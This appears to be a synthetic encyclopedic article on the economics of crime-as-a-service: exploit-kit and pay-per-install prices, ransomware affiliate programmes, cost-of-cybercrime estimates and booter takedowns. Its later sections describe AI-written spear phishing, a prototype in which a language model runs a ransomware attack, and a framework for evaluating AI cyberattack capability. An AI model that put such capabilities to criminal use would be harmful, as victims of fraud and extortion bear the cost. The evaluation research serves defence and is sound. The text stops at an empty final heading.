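# Crime-as-a-service and the economics of AI-enabled cybercrime

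## How cybercrime came to be sold as a service

Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of one step of a crime, with support, to a buyer who doesn't need to know how that step works. The term is used mainly for computer crime, where the steps include finding a flaw in widely used software, using it to break into other people's machines, keeping control of them, running malicious programs (malware) on them and turning the proceeds into spendable money. One person can do all of this, but few are good at every step, and over roughly the past twenty years specialists have begun selling only their own. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes the result as "a loose federation of specialists" from whom a criminal buys components separately.

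An AI model that helps a novice lowers the barrier to entry, meaning whatever a newcomer needs to start a given crime, such as skill, money or contacts. But the trade in cybercrime services let novices buy skill long before they could ask a chatbot for it, so any help from AI should be measured against the price they paid.

Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *Cybercrime as a Service* (Mauko, Johnson and Mariconti, 2026), a review of 195 academic and other publications, defines it as a skilled actor offering a whole attack to subscribers without technical knowledge. The wider sense fits the historical markets better, because much of what is sold is only part of an attack.

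### From tools to services

In the 1980s, people usually pictured a computer criminal as a highly skilled individual. Criminologists later described a very small core who write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), a slightly wider group who package and sell them, and a large crowd with little skill who run the packages. Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, argue that selling tools could enlarge this crowd only to a limited extent. A buyer still had to find an honest seller in a community full of scams, often pay a large sum, get the tool working and then cash out. On their account, these trades grew large only where somebody ran shared infrastructure and rented it to everyone else.

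A clear example is Zeus, a program for stealing from online bank customers that appeared in 2007 and sold for several thousand dollars a copy. The buyer had to obtain or write a separate configuration for each bank and find a way to spread the program. Then the source code leaked, and the market for the program disappeared. Sellers began charging a monthly fee to set Zeus up and maintain it for the customer. People paid even though the software was now free, which suggests that they had always needed help running it as well as the program itself.

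Owners of botnets, which are networks of infected machines under remote control, also started renting out spare capacity. One offshoot is the "booter", a website that charges a fee to knock a chosen target offline by flooding it with traffic. Such attacks had been a protest tactic, and later a weapon for small groups with their own botnets. Booters opened them to a mass market, and much of the demand came from online gamers who wanted to disconnect their opponents.

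### The exploit kit

An exploit kit is a packaged set of attacks on browser flaws, sold or rented to people who supply their own victims and malware. A victim visits a web page, often on a hacked legitimate site, and the page redirects the browser to a server running the kit. If one of the attacks works, the server installs the client's malware. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012), the main study of the business, describes this as separating the compromise of a machine from profiting from it. The kit's author has to understand browsers and the client has to understand bank fraud, but neither needs the other's expertise.

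Kits date back at least to 2006, and their developers at first charged one-time fees, as ordinary software firms did. A licence for a kit called Phoenix cost $400 in late 2009 and $2,200 or more by the time of the study. The developer of Blackhole, the most successful kit of the period, instead rented out a ready-made server with full support, at prices from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month, and handled the hosting, web addresses and updates. Grier and colleagues could not explain why a month cost only ten times as much as an hour, but they found that the median site hosting an exploit stayed up for two and a half hours. This may explain why clients wanted a service, since a client who bought only the software would have had to keep replacing the sites it ran on.

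To find out how much malware depended on such kits, the team took about 77,000 malicious web addresses from Google's Safe Browsing system, which scans the web for pages that attack visitors, and added a crowd-sourced list of addresses known to lead to kits. From these they collected more than 10,000 distinct programs in the spring of 2012. They ran each program in an environment that kept its traffic off the internet, grouped the programs automatically by behaviour, and had analysts identify each group's malware family and how it made money. For comparison, they did the same with programs from email attachments, pirated downloads and other sources.

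Blackhole accounted for 29% of the malicious addresses. Browser attacks spread 32 malware families, compared with six in the email attachments, where worms nearly nine years old were most common. Of the sites that used kits, 77% served a single family, but Blackhole's sites together served more of the prominent families than any other kit's. This is what one would expect if Blackhole were rented to many customers, each running a separate business. Incognito, the second most popular kit, did not fit this pattern, as 92% of the domains leading to it delivered the same password-stealing program. Kits may also have been more common than the researchers could confirm. About 47% of the initial domains led to a recognisable kit, but another 49% linked straight to a malicious program, and the researchers could not tell whether a kit was involved.

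### What an infected machine cost

The prices in the study allow a rough calculation. One service that bought web traffic and passed it to Blackhole paid site owners between $0.80 and $3.00 per thousand visits. Blackhole infected between 9 and 14% of visitors. The traffic cost of one infected machine is then

price per thousand visits ÷ (1,000 × infection rate).

Traffic cost about 0.6 cents per infected machine ($0.80 ÷ 140) with the cheapest traffic and the best infection rate, and about 3.3 cents ($3.00 ÷ 90) with the most expensive traffic and the worst rate. A month's rent for the kit, at $500, added five cents per machine for a client who infected 10,000 machines and half a cent for one who infected 100,000, so a small operator spent more on rent than on traffic. The infection rate is the least certain figure because it comes from a few screenshots of Blackhole's own control panel.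 Even if the true rate were a third as high, traffic would have cost at most ten cents per machine.

A buyer who did not want to handle traffic or kits could hire a pay-per-install service to put malware on other people's machines. The client supplied the program, and the service paid affiliates, who infected machines by their own methods, a commission on each confirmed installation. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues (2011) infiltrated four of these services between August 2010 and February 2011 and collected over a million of the programs they were distributing. A thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the most sought-after countries, often the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the least popular regions, mostly in Asia.

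An American or British machine therefore cost 10 to 18 cents, several times the traffic cost calculated above. Not all of the difference was profit, because the price also had to cover payments to affiliates and failed attempts. Pay-per-install clients also got finished installations in a country of their choice, while traffic buyers took visitors of any quality.

Pay-per-install had drawbacks. Providers put several clients' programs on the same machine, and each addition made the owner more likely to notice something wrong. Some affiliates apparently bought installations from the same service they sold them to, to profit from price differences. Still, twelve of the twenty most widespread malware families at the time used pay-per-install, and it was cheap enough for a botnet's owner to rebuild from nothing after a police takedown. Less plainly criminal firms paid comparable prices. Makers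 of unwanted software such as ad injectors spent $0.10 to $1.50 per installation on commercial networks, according to *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*.

Exploits were much more expensive. For *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) spent about six months building a credible identity to get into a prominent Russian cybercrime forum, then analysed its trade from 2010 to 2017. The sample contains 89 exploits in 38 packages. Packages sold on their own, usually with a single exploit, averaged about $3,000 and went as high as $8,000, and the buyer still had to deliver the attack. Exploit kits contained about seven exploits on average and rented for $150 to $2,000, with a median of $400, typically for two or three weeks. Kit prices fell over the period while malware packages with built-in exploits became more expensive,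 but the sample included only six kits, so the evidence for the fall in kit prices is weak.

Allodi also checked which of these exploits appeared in mass attacks recorded by the security company Symantec, and found that those in expensive packages appeared less often. In the fitted model, doubling a package's price is associated with roughly half the odds of mass use, holding constant the flaw's severity and the amount of forum discussion. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 12 of the 78 exploits in this test never appeared in Symantec's records, and the correlation does not show that price affects use. But if it does, anything that makes an attack cheaper to acquire should make it more common, which is the main economic reason to worry about AI in cybercrime.

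### The chores

A rented service needs people to maintain it. Collier and colleagues conducted eleven interviews with people who ran or maintained booters, and read a large archive of posts from criminal forums and chat channels. The interviewees spent most of their time renting and configuring servers, moving when a hosting company threw them out, and answering customers who could not work the website. On the forums where such services find buyers, moderators screened posts by hand, either unpaid or for small sums, often around $20 a month.

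Maintaining these services earns little respect among hackers, and people tire of it. One wrote, "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it", referring to a well-known family of botnet malware. Small booters resell the capacity of large ones, and one provider said that 70% of his power came from other sites. When a few competent administrators quit, many services can therefore go down. In this part of the trade, the bottleneck on growth is the supply of people willing to do tedious maintenance reliably.

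Booters are at the cheap end of cybercrime, and the interviewees were people who answered a request posted in the booters' chat channels. A ransomware crew earning large sums may well find it easier to keep staff. But Collier and colleagues see the same kind of labour in pay-per-install and in the customer support that ransomware gangs give victims. They point out that the people doing this work mostly lack the skill to automate it.

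There is also some doubt about how much of a crime a buyer can outsource. *Entanglement* (2022), a study of the cybercrime connections of an internet marketing forum, cites two earlier studies that counted "as-a-service" advertisements on underground forums and found relatively few. One explanation is that the critical steps are hard to hand over to a stranger. Another, which *Entanglement* offers, is that many of the tasks require IT expertise but no secrecy, so a criminal can hire an ordinary contractor who never learns what the work is for. If the first explanation is right, skill was still scarce for many would-be criminals, and AI could supply skills that the market did not. The second would mean that more skilled help was available than the forum advertisements suggest.

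### Ransomware affiliates and access brokers

Ransomware succeeded the exploit kit as the best-known criminal service. It is malware that locks or steals a victim's data so that its operators can demand payment. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) counts more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. Many are platforms with affiliate programmes that almost anyone can join. The affiliate carries out the attack. The platform provides the malware and can also supply botnets to deliver it, money laundering, ransom negotiation and a site for publishing stolen files. One group, DragonForce, will also analyse the stolen data and draft the threatening letters and call scripts, for a fee that can exceed 20% of the ransom.

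Qilin, a dominant ransomware platform in 2025, lets affiliates keep 80 to 85% of each ransom. Blackhole customers owed rent even if their infections earned nothing, but Qilin takes its share from the proceeds, so affiliates risk less money up front and the platform has a reason to help them succeed. Some platforms do charge for entry, though the fee can be small. Access to LockBit 5.0, released in September 2025, costs about $500, the same as a month of Blackhole in 2012. LockBit had by then been through a police takedown and a leak of its internal data, so the low price may reflect its damaged reputation more than the going rate.

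Affiliates who cannot break into a company themselves can buy access to an already compromised network from an initial access broker. Singh (2026), writing for the security firm WithSecure in *The Changing Economics of Cybercrime-as-a-Service*, says this division of labour looked like a trend in 2023 and now treats it as the baseline. Security firms have a commercial interest in threats appearing serious, but Europol also lists brokers among the common routes into a victim's network. Older kinds of service have survived too. Smokeloader, a botnet that police disrupted in an operation coordinated by Europol, ran as a pay-per-install service, much like those that Caballero and colleagues infiltrated about fifteen years earlier.

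The customers have changed more than the services. Doyle and Moschetta (2026) write in *Tracking the unseen* that the trade opened cybercrime to organised criminals with relatively little technical expertise. They connect this with a change in culture. Offenders had generally avoided causing deaths or injuries for fear of police attention, they write, but attacks that shut down hospitals have since become common. According to Europol, state-backed groups buy from the same sellers. Mauko and colleagues expect further commercialisation to make cybercrime even easier to enter and the services harder for the authorities to close.

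The most capable groups buy the fewest services. Europol describes closed ransomware groups, such as Cl0p, whose members have probably worked together for years. They write their own malware, run much of their own infrastructure and carry out the attacks themselves. They are harder to identify partly because they use fewer commercial services and so leave fewer traces in the data that police seize or rivals leak. Other criminals leave a record with the seller each time they buy, and police may seize that record if the seller is arrested.

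## What cybercrime costs, and who pays

In the early 2010s a criminal could get malware onto an American's computer for less than 20 cents, while the owner might spend hundreds of dollars removing it. Economists who study cybercrime have tried to measure this gap between what criminals gain and what everyone else pays. The best-known attempt was a response to a report that the British government commissioned from Detica, part of the defence company BAE, and published in February 2011. The report put the annual cost of cybercrime to the UK at £27bn, or about 1.8% of GDP, and attributed £21bn of this to companies, mostly through espionage and stolen business secrets. Few experts believed the estimate, and the chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence asked a group of security researchers to work out what was known, what could reasonably be estimated and what was guesswork.

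*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012), a reply to Detica's estimates, found "no obvious foundation" for the largest items, including £9.6bn for stolen intellectual property. It left industrial espionage and extortion out of its own estimates for lack of reliable evidence, so any real losses from those crimes are missing.

### Four categories of cost

Anderson and colleagues separate what criminals receive from three kinds of cost to other people. Phishing, in which a criminal impersonates a bank to obtain customers' passwords, illustrates all four categories:

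- **Criminal revenue** is the gross receipts of a crime, before the criminal's expenses. Here it is the money withdrawn from victims' accounts.
- **Direct losses** are the money, damage and time that the crime costs its victims. They include the stolen money and the hours spent restoring access to an account.
- **Indirect losses** are costs that a type of crime imposes on society whether or not a given attack succeeds. Customers who distrust online banking keep using branches, for example, which cost banks more to run.
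- **Defence costs** are the cost of prevention, including spam filters, fraud detection, policing and the inconvenience of a genuine message that ends up in the spam folder.

The cost to society is then

direct losses + indirect losses + defence costs.

Criminal revenue does not appear in the sum because direct losses already include the stolen money.

Botnet costs are hard to assign to individual crimes because the same infected machines can send spam, steal passwords and knock websites offline. Including the cost of cleaning up those machines under each crime would count the same money several times. Anderson and colleagues therefore list shared infrastructure separately and treat the harm it does as an indirect loss. They estimate that botnet owners earned only a few million dollars a year worldwide from the business, too little to include in their summary of costs. Botnets are cheap to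 run partly because the owners of the infected machines have paid for the hardware.

### Where defence costs more than crime

The balance between these costs depends on the crime. Tax and welfare fraud, which now count as computer crime largely because people file their claims online, cost the typical citizen a few hundred dollars a year, and preventing and punishing them costs much less than the amounts stolen. Anderson and colleagues estimate that crimes that exist only because of the internet, such as selling fake antivirus software, earn criminals a couple of dollars per citizen per year, but that the indirect and defence costs are at least ten times as high.

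Payment card fraud is harder to classify because the paper's abstract and conclusion describe its costs differently. In the abstract, indirect and defence costs together are roughly comparable to what the criminals earn. In the conclusion, defence costs alone are comparable to losses, and indirect costs are several times higher. The paper's global figures are closer to the conclusion, with about $9.2bn in card fraud, $2.4bn in defence costs and $30bn in indirect losses.

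Two-thirds of that $30bn comes from merchants who refuse orders for fear of fraud. In a survey by Cybersource, a company that sells fraud prevention, merchants said they rejected 4.3% of orders for this reason. Anderson and colleagues assumed that a capable firm might turn away valid orders worth 2% of its online turnover. They applied that rate to British online shopping, worth about £50bn, and scaled the result up to $20bn for the world. But a customer whose order is refused can often buy the same thing elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues allowed for such switching when they counted shoppers who avoid the internet, but not when they counted refused orders, so the $20bn is probably too high.

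Their most striking example is spam. The botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7m, mainly by advertising unlicensed medicines, while the world probably spent more than $1bn to prevent spam. If a third of that spending was due to this botnet, prevention cost over 120 times what the owners earned. Removing the botnet would not have saved all that money, though, because other criminals could have used the same advertising channel.

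### Ten to one, roughly

The paper's summary of global costs allows a broader version of this comparison. The new computer crimes add up to about $2.5bn a year, leaving out what banks spend on countermeasures. That sum mixes criminal revenue with victims' losses, because the researchers used whichever they could find. The costs on the other side are those of shared infrastructure, plus the banks' countermeasures:

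| Cost | Global estimate |
|---|---|
| Users cleaning up infected machines | $10bn |
| General defences of firms | $10bn |
| Antivirus software | $3.4bn |
| Patching software flaws | $1bn |
| Banks' technical countermeasures | $1bn |
| Law enforcement | $0.4bn |
| Clean-up by internet providers | $0.04bn |
| **Total** | **about $25.8bn** |

Dividing $25.8bn by $2.5bn gives a ratio of roughly ten to one, but two rough estimates of $10bn each make up most of the larger sum. The estimate for users draws on a 2007 American consumer survey whose reliability Anderson and colleagues call "highly questionable". For firms, they assumed the same cost and wrote that probably only the order of magnitude was right. Cutting both estimates by 90% leaves about $7.8bn and lowers the ratio to about three to one.

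The estimate of criminal gains is just as uncertain. Its largest entry is $1bn for advance-fee fraud, where victims pay a small sum in the hope of receiving a large one. Anderson and colleagues admit they had no real evidence for this number and suspect it is too high. Without it, the ratio rises to almost eighteen to one. But criminals also use infected machines for card fraud, and counting the $4.2bn of online card fraud among the gains lowers the original ratio to about four to one. Defence and indirect costs exceed criminal gains in both cases, but "ten times" is only a rough estimate.

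Anderson and colleagues refused to publish totals of this kind because they feared that people would quote a precise-looking total without the caveats. Their British figures for new computer crimes add up to about $170m, which is less than the next item in their list, online card fraud, and much less than several later items that are very rough estimates.

### Why the costs are so high

One cause is an externality, a cost that one person's behaviour imposes on others. The owner of an infected computer may barely notice that it is sending spam and so has little reason to pay for cleaning it up, but everyone who receives the spam needs a filter.

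Local police have less motive and less opportunity to act when the victims and the offender live in different countries. Anderson and colleagues argue that arresting spammers would make more sense than having internet providers spend hundreds of millions of dollars coping with spam, but that Russia had not cooperated enough to make the arrests possible.

Firms also pass losses on to one another and to their customers. British banks routinely charged disputed card payments back to the merchant if nobody had entered a PIN, which gave merchants a reason to claim wrongly that somebody had. Anderson and colleagues suspect that part of the fall in banks' reported losses after 2008 came from this shift in liability. Companies that lose customers' data may also escape part of the cost. net.wars' *The Sutton effect* (2026), a report from a workshop on security economics, describes a study of three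 major breaches. In two of them, the companies' settlements with consumers were less than the researchers' lowest estimate of the actual cost.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that society should perhaps spend less on anticipating computer crime, through products such as antivirus software and firewalls, and much more on catching and punishing offenders. They put global spending on law enforcement against cybercrime at $400m a year, less than an eighth of spending on antivirus software. They also argue that a small number of gangs are behind many incidents, so a few successful investigations could prevent a lot of crime.

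According to British government figures from 2005, the average robbery yielded £109 and the average burglary £846, but the criminal justice system spent £2,601 on each robbery and £1,137 on each burglary. The state spends more on robbery because it does much more harm than the sum stolen suggests. New computer crimes also do harm out of proportion to what they bring in, yet offenders tend to get shorter sentences than burglars. In *Debunking cybercrime myths*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the study, the researchers proposed that the British government improve the police's ability to investigate cybercrime and strengthen consumer protection, instead of giving most of its cybersecurity budget to the intelligence agency GCHQ.

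### Is the defence wasted?

A high ratio does not by itself show that society spends too much on defence. Anderson and colleagues say a government should keep adding to defence as long as each extra pound reduces direct and indirect losses by at least a pound. A ratio of totals does not show what the next pound would achieve. If spam filters cost $1bn and spammers earn very little, the filters may be a waste of money, or they may be the reason spammers earn so little. The answer depends on what spammers would earn without filters, which the paper does not estimate.

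Some evidence suggests that defence works. In the talk *Plus Ça Change*, Clayton (2019), a co-author of the paper, reported that British fraud in online and other remote card payments had doubled in value since 2012 while payment volume had more than doubled. He credited better analytics and chip-and-PIN cards. But defences can move crime elsewhere. As British cash machines stopped accepting the magnetic stripe on chip cards, criminals took forged cards abroad, and by 2010 overseas fraud on British cards had reached £93.9m a year. The argument for more policing therefore seems stronger than the argument for less defence, since so little was spent on police to begin with.

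The 2012 estimates also describe costs at a single point in time. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that markets for stolen card data, crime software and botnet rental added little directly to their figures but had enabled other crimes to grow since the mid-2000s. A yearly account of costs can therefore make a service look unimportant even if many other crimes depend on it.

The researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley have shown that surveys of cybercrime losses tend to exaggerate, because few respondents are victims and a handful of very large answers can determine the average. The 2012 phishing estimate has this weakness because it multiplies the number of people who gave their details to phishing sites, between 280,000 and 560,000 a year, by a survey's average loss of $572. Anderson and colleagues call the $572 "extremely suspect", and the $320m in their summary also assumes the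 highest number of victims. A lower figure for phishing would widen the gap between criminal gains and defence costs.

Riek, Böhme and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the costs of consumer-facing cybercrime*, adapted the 2012 framework for a survey designed to limit the effect of extreme answers. They asked 6,394 internet users in six European countries about seven types of crime and how they protected themselves. They valued people's time at the median hourly wage. Over five years, protection cost the average consumer between three times (Estonia) and eight times (the Netherlands) as much as crime did. In Germany, protection cost €332 and crime cost €49. Three-quarters of the German protection cost was time, but cash spending on protection also exceeded cash losses in every country.

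The survey covers only consumers and leaves out indirect losses, but it supports the 2012 finding without relying on the two $10bn guesses. Its method probably overstates the ratio of protection spending to losses, though. Riek and colleagues based their money estimates on the median to limit the effect of outliers. Among scam victims who lost money, the median loss was €176 and the mean €1,078, a difference they attribute to one person who reported losing €30,000. If such reports are accurate, rare large losses belong in the total. Protection spending varied much less, so using means would narrow the gap between spending and losses.

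### Later estimates

Most of the original team, with three new members, repeated the study in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and found the same overall pattern. Tax and welfare fraud still cost the typical citizen hundreds of dollars a year, payment fraud tens of dollars and the new computer crimes tens of cents. Defending against the infrastructure behind payment fraud and the new crimes cost tens of dollars. In 2012, "tens of cents" per citizen was what a common type of scam earned, and all the scams together came to a couple of dollars, so the gap between defence costs and criminal earnings may be smaller than the hundred to one these figures suggest. The researchers again advised spending less on anticipation and more on response, and added that the authorities were particularly bad at prosecuting people who run infrastructure for other criminals.

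Victim surveys later confirmed a 2012 guess that about half of all property crime takes place online, but the mix of crimes had changed considerably. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive to get a company to send money. Losses from it reported in American complaints to the FBI rose from $226m in 2014 to $1.3bn in 2018. Clayton put crimes involving cryptocurrencies at around $2bn a year. Together with the 2018 losses from business email compromise, that exceeds the $2.5bn total for new computer crimes in 2012, although business email compromise could also count as an old fraud in a new form. Sales of unlicensed medicines and pirated software had fallen, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*. Clayton still concluded that defence costs outweighed actual losses.

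In a more recent estimate, by contrast, defence costs much less than crime. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the total at about $500bn a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100bn to $1 trillion. Individuals' direct losses make up about $200bn, businesses' losses and clean-up another $200bn, and additional defence spending $100bn.

Differences in definition explain much of this. Lukosiute and colleagues include many kinds of online fraud, leave out indirect losses such as lost trust, and group businesses' clean-up costs with their losses. Clean-up makes up about $125bn of the $200bn for businesses. They also guessed that the roughly $200bn the world spends on cybersecurity is split evenly between prevention and response. Their result is consistent with the 2012 finding about the new computer crimes, but it shows that the finding cannot be extended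 to online crime in general, because the money taken from victims is a large part of the cost of ordinary fraud.

### Does policing work?

The advice to spend more on policing assumes that police can reduce cybercrime. The market for booters offers a way to test this because the data on it are unusually good. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used data from decoy machines that attackers had unknowingly enlisted, and the running totals of attacks that booters publish to attract customers. It modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for seasonal changes and an upward trend, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's estimate. Five such periods coincided with known events.

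After the FBI arrested three booter operators and seized 15 web addresses in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks. They had fallen by a similar amount for 13 weeks after HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section in 2016. When police took down a single large booter, Webstresser, in April 2018, the drop was smaller and lasted three weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled at the same time, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation. Court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks.

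Collier and colleagues first identified drops in attacks and then matched them to events, so some of the matches could be coincidences. Differences between countries make this less likely. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell significantly in the United States and several European countries but not in Russia, where the authorities' approach to extradition gives offenders less to fear.

A larger operation had a shorter effect. Police in several countries seized 49 web addresses belonging to the biggest booters in December 2022, which took about half the market offline, and seized 13 more in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40% for about six weeks at most after the first wave, and hardly fell after the second. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day. They had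 80 to 90% fewer visitors, and some operators left the business, but the two major booters survived both waves, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*.

These studies show that police can suppress a criminal market for weeks, but probably have to keep intervening to suppress it for longer. The studies do not estimate the monetary value of the attacks prevented, so they cannot show that policing is better value than antivirus software. Booters may also be easy to disrupt. In slides about their study, Collier and colleagues say it is unusual for interventions to work at all.

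One of the cheapest measures against booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, was also among the most effective. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that warned people in the UK who searched for booters that these attacks are illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets kept rising. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, but its apparent effect vanished shortly after the advertisements stopped.

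## Estimating how AI changes the costs of crime

Police operations against booters made the business riskier and more troublesome to run. AI could have the opposite effect by taking over work that criminals now do themselves or buy from others. A novice who can rent a step for $500 saves at most $500 if AI does it for nothing, even if learning the skill would have taken years. The saving on one step is

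saving = min(own cost, rental price) − min(own cost, rental price, AI cost),

where "min" means the lowest of the figures in brackets. The rental price should include the trouble of finding an honest seller. The AI cost should include the time spent checking the output and dealing with guardrails, the measures by which a developer makes its model refuse or limit harmful uses. If AI costs more than the cheapest existing option, the saving is zero. If the criminal cannot do the step and nobody sells it, AI makes possible a crime that was out of reach before.

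Suppose an operation costs $10,000, including $500 for rented malware and $6,000 for labour (all three figures are invented). Using AI to replace the malware for free would cut the total cost by 5%, while using it to halve the labour cost would cut the total by 30%, even if the work is only answering messages.

Romance-baiting, in which a fraudster builds an online relationship with a victim before taking their money, is labour-intensive. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), most of the labour goes into winning the victim's trust, which also seems the easiest part to automate. But the gangs behind it use trafficked or coerced workers, each handling dozens of conversations at once. If the gangs pay these workers little, AI would save less money than would be expected from the hours worked.

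### Which victims are worth attacking

Most internet users neglect basic precautions, yet few become victims in any year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) explains this by distinguishing scalable attacks from targeted ones. The cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, hardly depends on how many people receive it, while the cost of a targeted attack rises in proportion to the number of victims because each one takes effort. Herley's example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, a targeted attacker who spent an hour on each victim, at the minimum wage, would reach 386 people for the same money.

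The targeted attacker therefore has to find people worth the effort. A target is worth attacking when

chance of success × value > cost.

If an attack costs $100 and has a 1% chance of success, it is profitable on average only when a success yields more than $10,000. If AI cuts the cost to $1 and the chance of success stays the same, that threshold falls to $100.

The number of worthwhile targets can grow faster than the cost falls, because wealth is very unevenly distributed. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of people worth more than V is proportional to 1/V^1.5. Lowering the threshold V a hundredfold then multiplies the number of targets by 100^1.5, or 1,000. The exponent is invented, and no real distribution follows this pattern down to the smallest values, but the example shows why people who were never worth an hour's work could start to receive targeted attacks.

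Attackers also have to work out which people are profitable to attack. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Herley imagines an attack that would be profitable against one person in 10,000, and an attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts to make a profit. The attacker must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as in the whole population (1/20 ÷ 1/10,000). Few traits are that informative. If each attempt cost a hundredth as much, the attacker would need only one success in 2,000, and the trait would need to be only five times as common.

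Gathering the information costs money too. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. AI that can search the web cheaply lowers that cost.

### Phishing for four cents

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested how well AI-written phishing emails work in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and sent each person one of four kinds of phishing email. Of the people sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked on a link. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when a person checked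 and corrected the tool's work. With about 25 people in each group, the three higher rates could each be off by more than 20 percentage points.

In a separate test on four targets, the researchers needed about 34 minutes to research each person and write the email by hand. The AI tool did both for about four cents. At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, the manual work would cost $19.58, almost 500 times as much as the AI tool. At the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, it would cost $3.10, nearly 80 times as much.

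The study's comparison of profits is less convincing. The human experts wrote one email about a research project and sent it to their whole group, but the calculation counts half an hour of expert time for every recipient. Under the middle estimate, in which 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment averaging $136, an American expert earns $31 an hour less from phishing than from an ordinary job, while a fully automated phisher earns $66 more. If the expert's half-hour is spread over 25 recipients, the loss becomes a gain of about $52. Heiding and colleagues reasonably object that one message would not suit a large and varied audience, and their estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable applies to large audiences. But for a small group with shared interests, reusing a good email is almost as profitable as full automation.

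Personalisation may be no more effective than it used to be. Herley cites an earlier experiment in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing and 72% for a targeted version. That is a ratio of 4.5, the same as between 12% and 54%. But the price has changed. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured the cost of generating a personalised email at between 0.2 and 0.4 cents.

Even the cheapest AI email is too expensive for some crimes. The spam campaign Herley discusses earned $0.000008 per email, so making it 4.5 times as effective would have added about $0.00003 per email, roughly a seventieth of what the cheapest AI email costs. Under Heiding and colleagues' middle assumptions, a personalised phishing email brings in about $1.70. AI personalisation is therefore better suited to frauds that take a substantial sum from each victim.

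The criminal must also turn a click into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", people who receive the stolen funds and send them on in a form that the bank can't recall. A mule is useful only once or twice, and Herley argues that the supply of mules limits the business of stealing bank passwords. If AI helps thieves steal more passwords but not recruit more mules, many of the passwords will go unused. Heiding and colleagues' profit estimates leave out the time needed to cash in, and they accept that the estimates are probably too high.

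Ransomware gangs have tended to choose large victims, and the average payment exceeded $2m by 2025, according to *Ransomware 3.0* (2025). The researchers built a prototype in which a language model runs the attack, and each run cost about $0.70 in AI usage. They expect such systems to make smaller victims profitable. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) warns that automated campaigns can now hit small firms even if they aren't valuable targets individually. But the $0.70 doesn't cover negotiating with victims or laundering the ransom, and those costs would take up a larger share of a small payment.

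### A basket of cyber goods

Phishing is often only the start of an attack, and the overall saving depends on which steps AI makes cheaper. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, propose to track this much as statisticians track inflation, with a "basket of cyber goods" made up of typical attacks. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, has four stages:

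1. **Choose the attacks.** The researchers examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's data on security incidents, and chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service.
2. **Find the bottlenecks.** They divided each attack into seven phases and looked for the ones that cost attackers most. Any phase that takes at least 10% of the total resources counts as a bottleneck.
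3. **Test AI on the bottlenecks.** The tests should show how quickly and reliably a model completes the work, how much skill its user needs, and whether it can repeat the task on many targets.
4. **Score the savings.** The results feed into a "cost differential score", which is higher the more a model could reduce attackers' costs.

For the second stage, ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen major attacks without AI, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. The researchers converted working days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year. Weaponisation, which includes building the malware, took 36% of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases. Reconnaissance took 19%, and installing the malware on the victim's system took 3%. Even if AI did all the weaponisation for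 free, the average attack would still cost almost two-thirds as much as before.

The experts imagined a Google employee doing the work, so their estimates reflect the cost of doing it in-house rather than the price of buying it. That makes sense for espionage with tools that nobody sells, but for ordinary ransomware it could greatly exaggerate the saving from AI. The survey's average estimate for weaponisation was $206,700, but an affiliate can join LockBit for about $500. To apply the framework to organised crime, one would first have to replace the experts' figures with market prices wherever a market exists.

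Rodriguez and colleagues ran the testing stage on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved 11 of 50 challenges, including four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard. They concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. They reported success rates and a chart of where savings looked likely, but did not estimate how much cheaper any attack had become.

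### What models can do now

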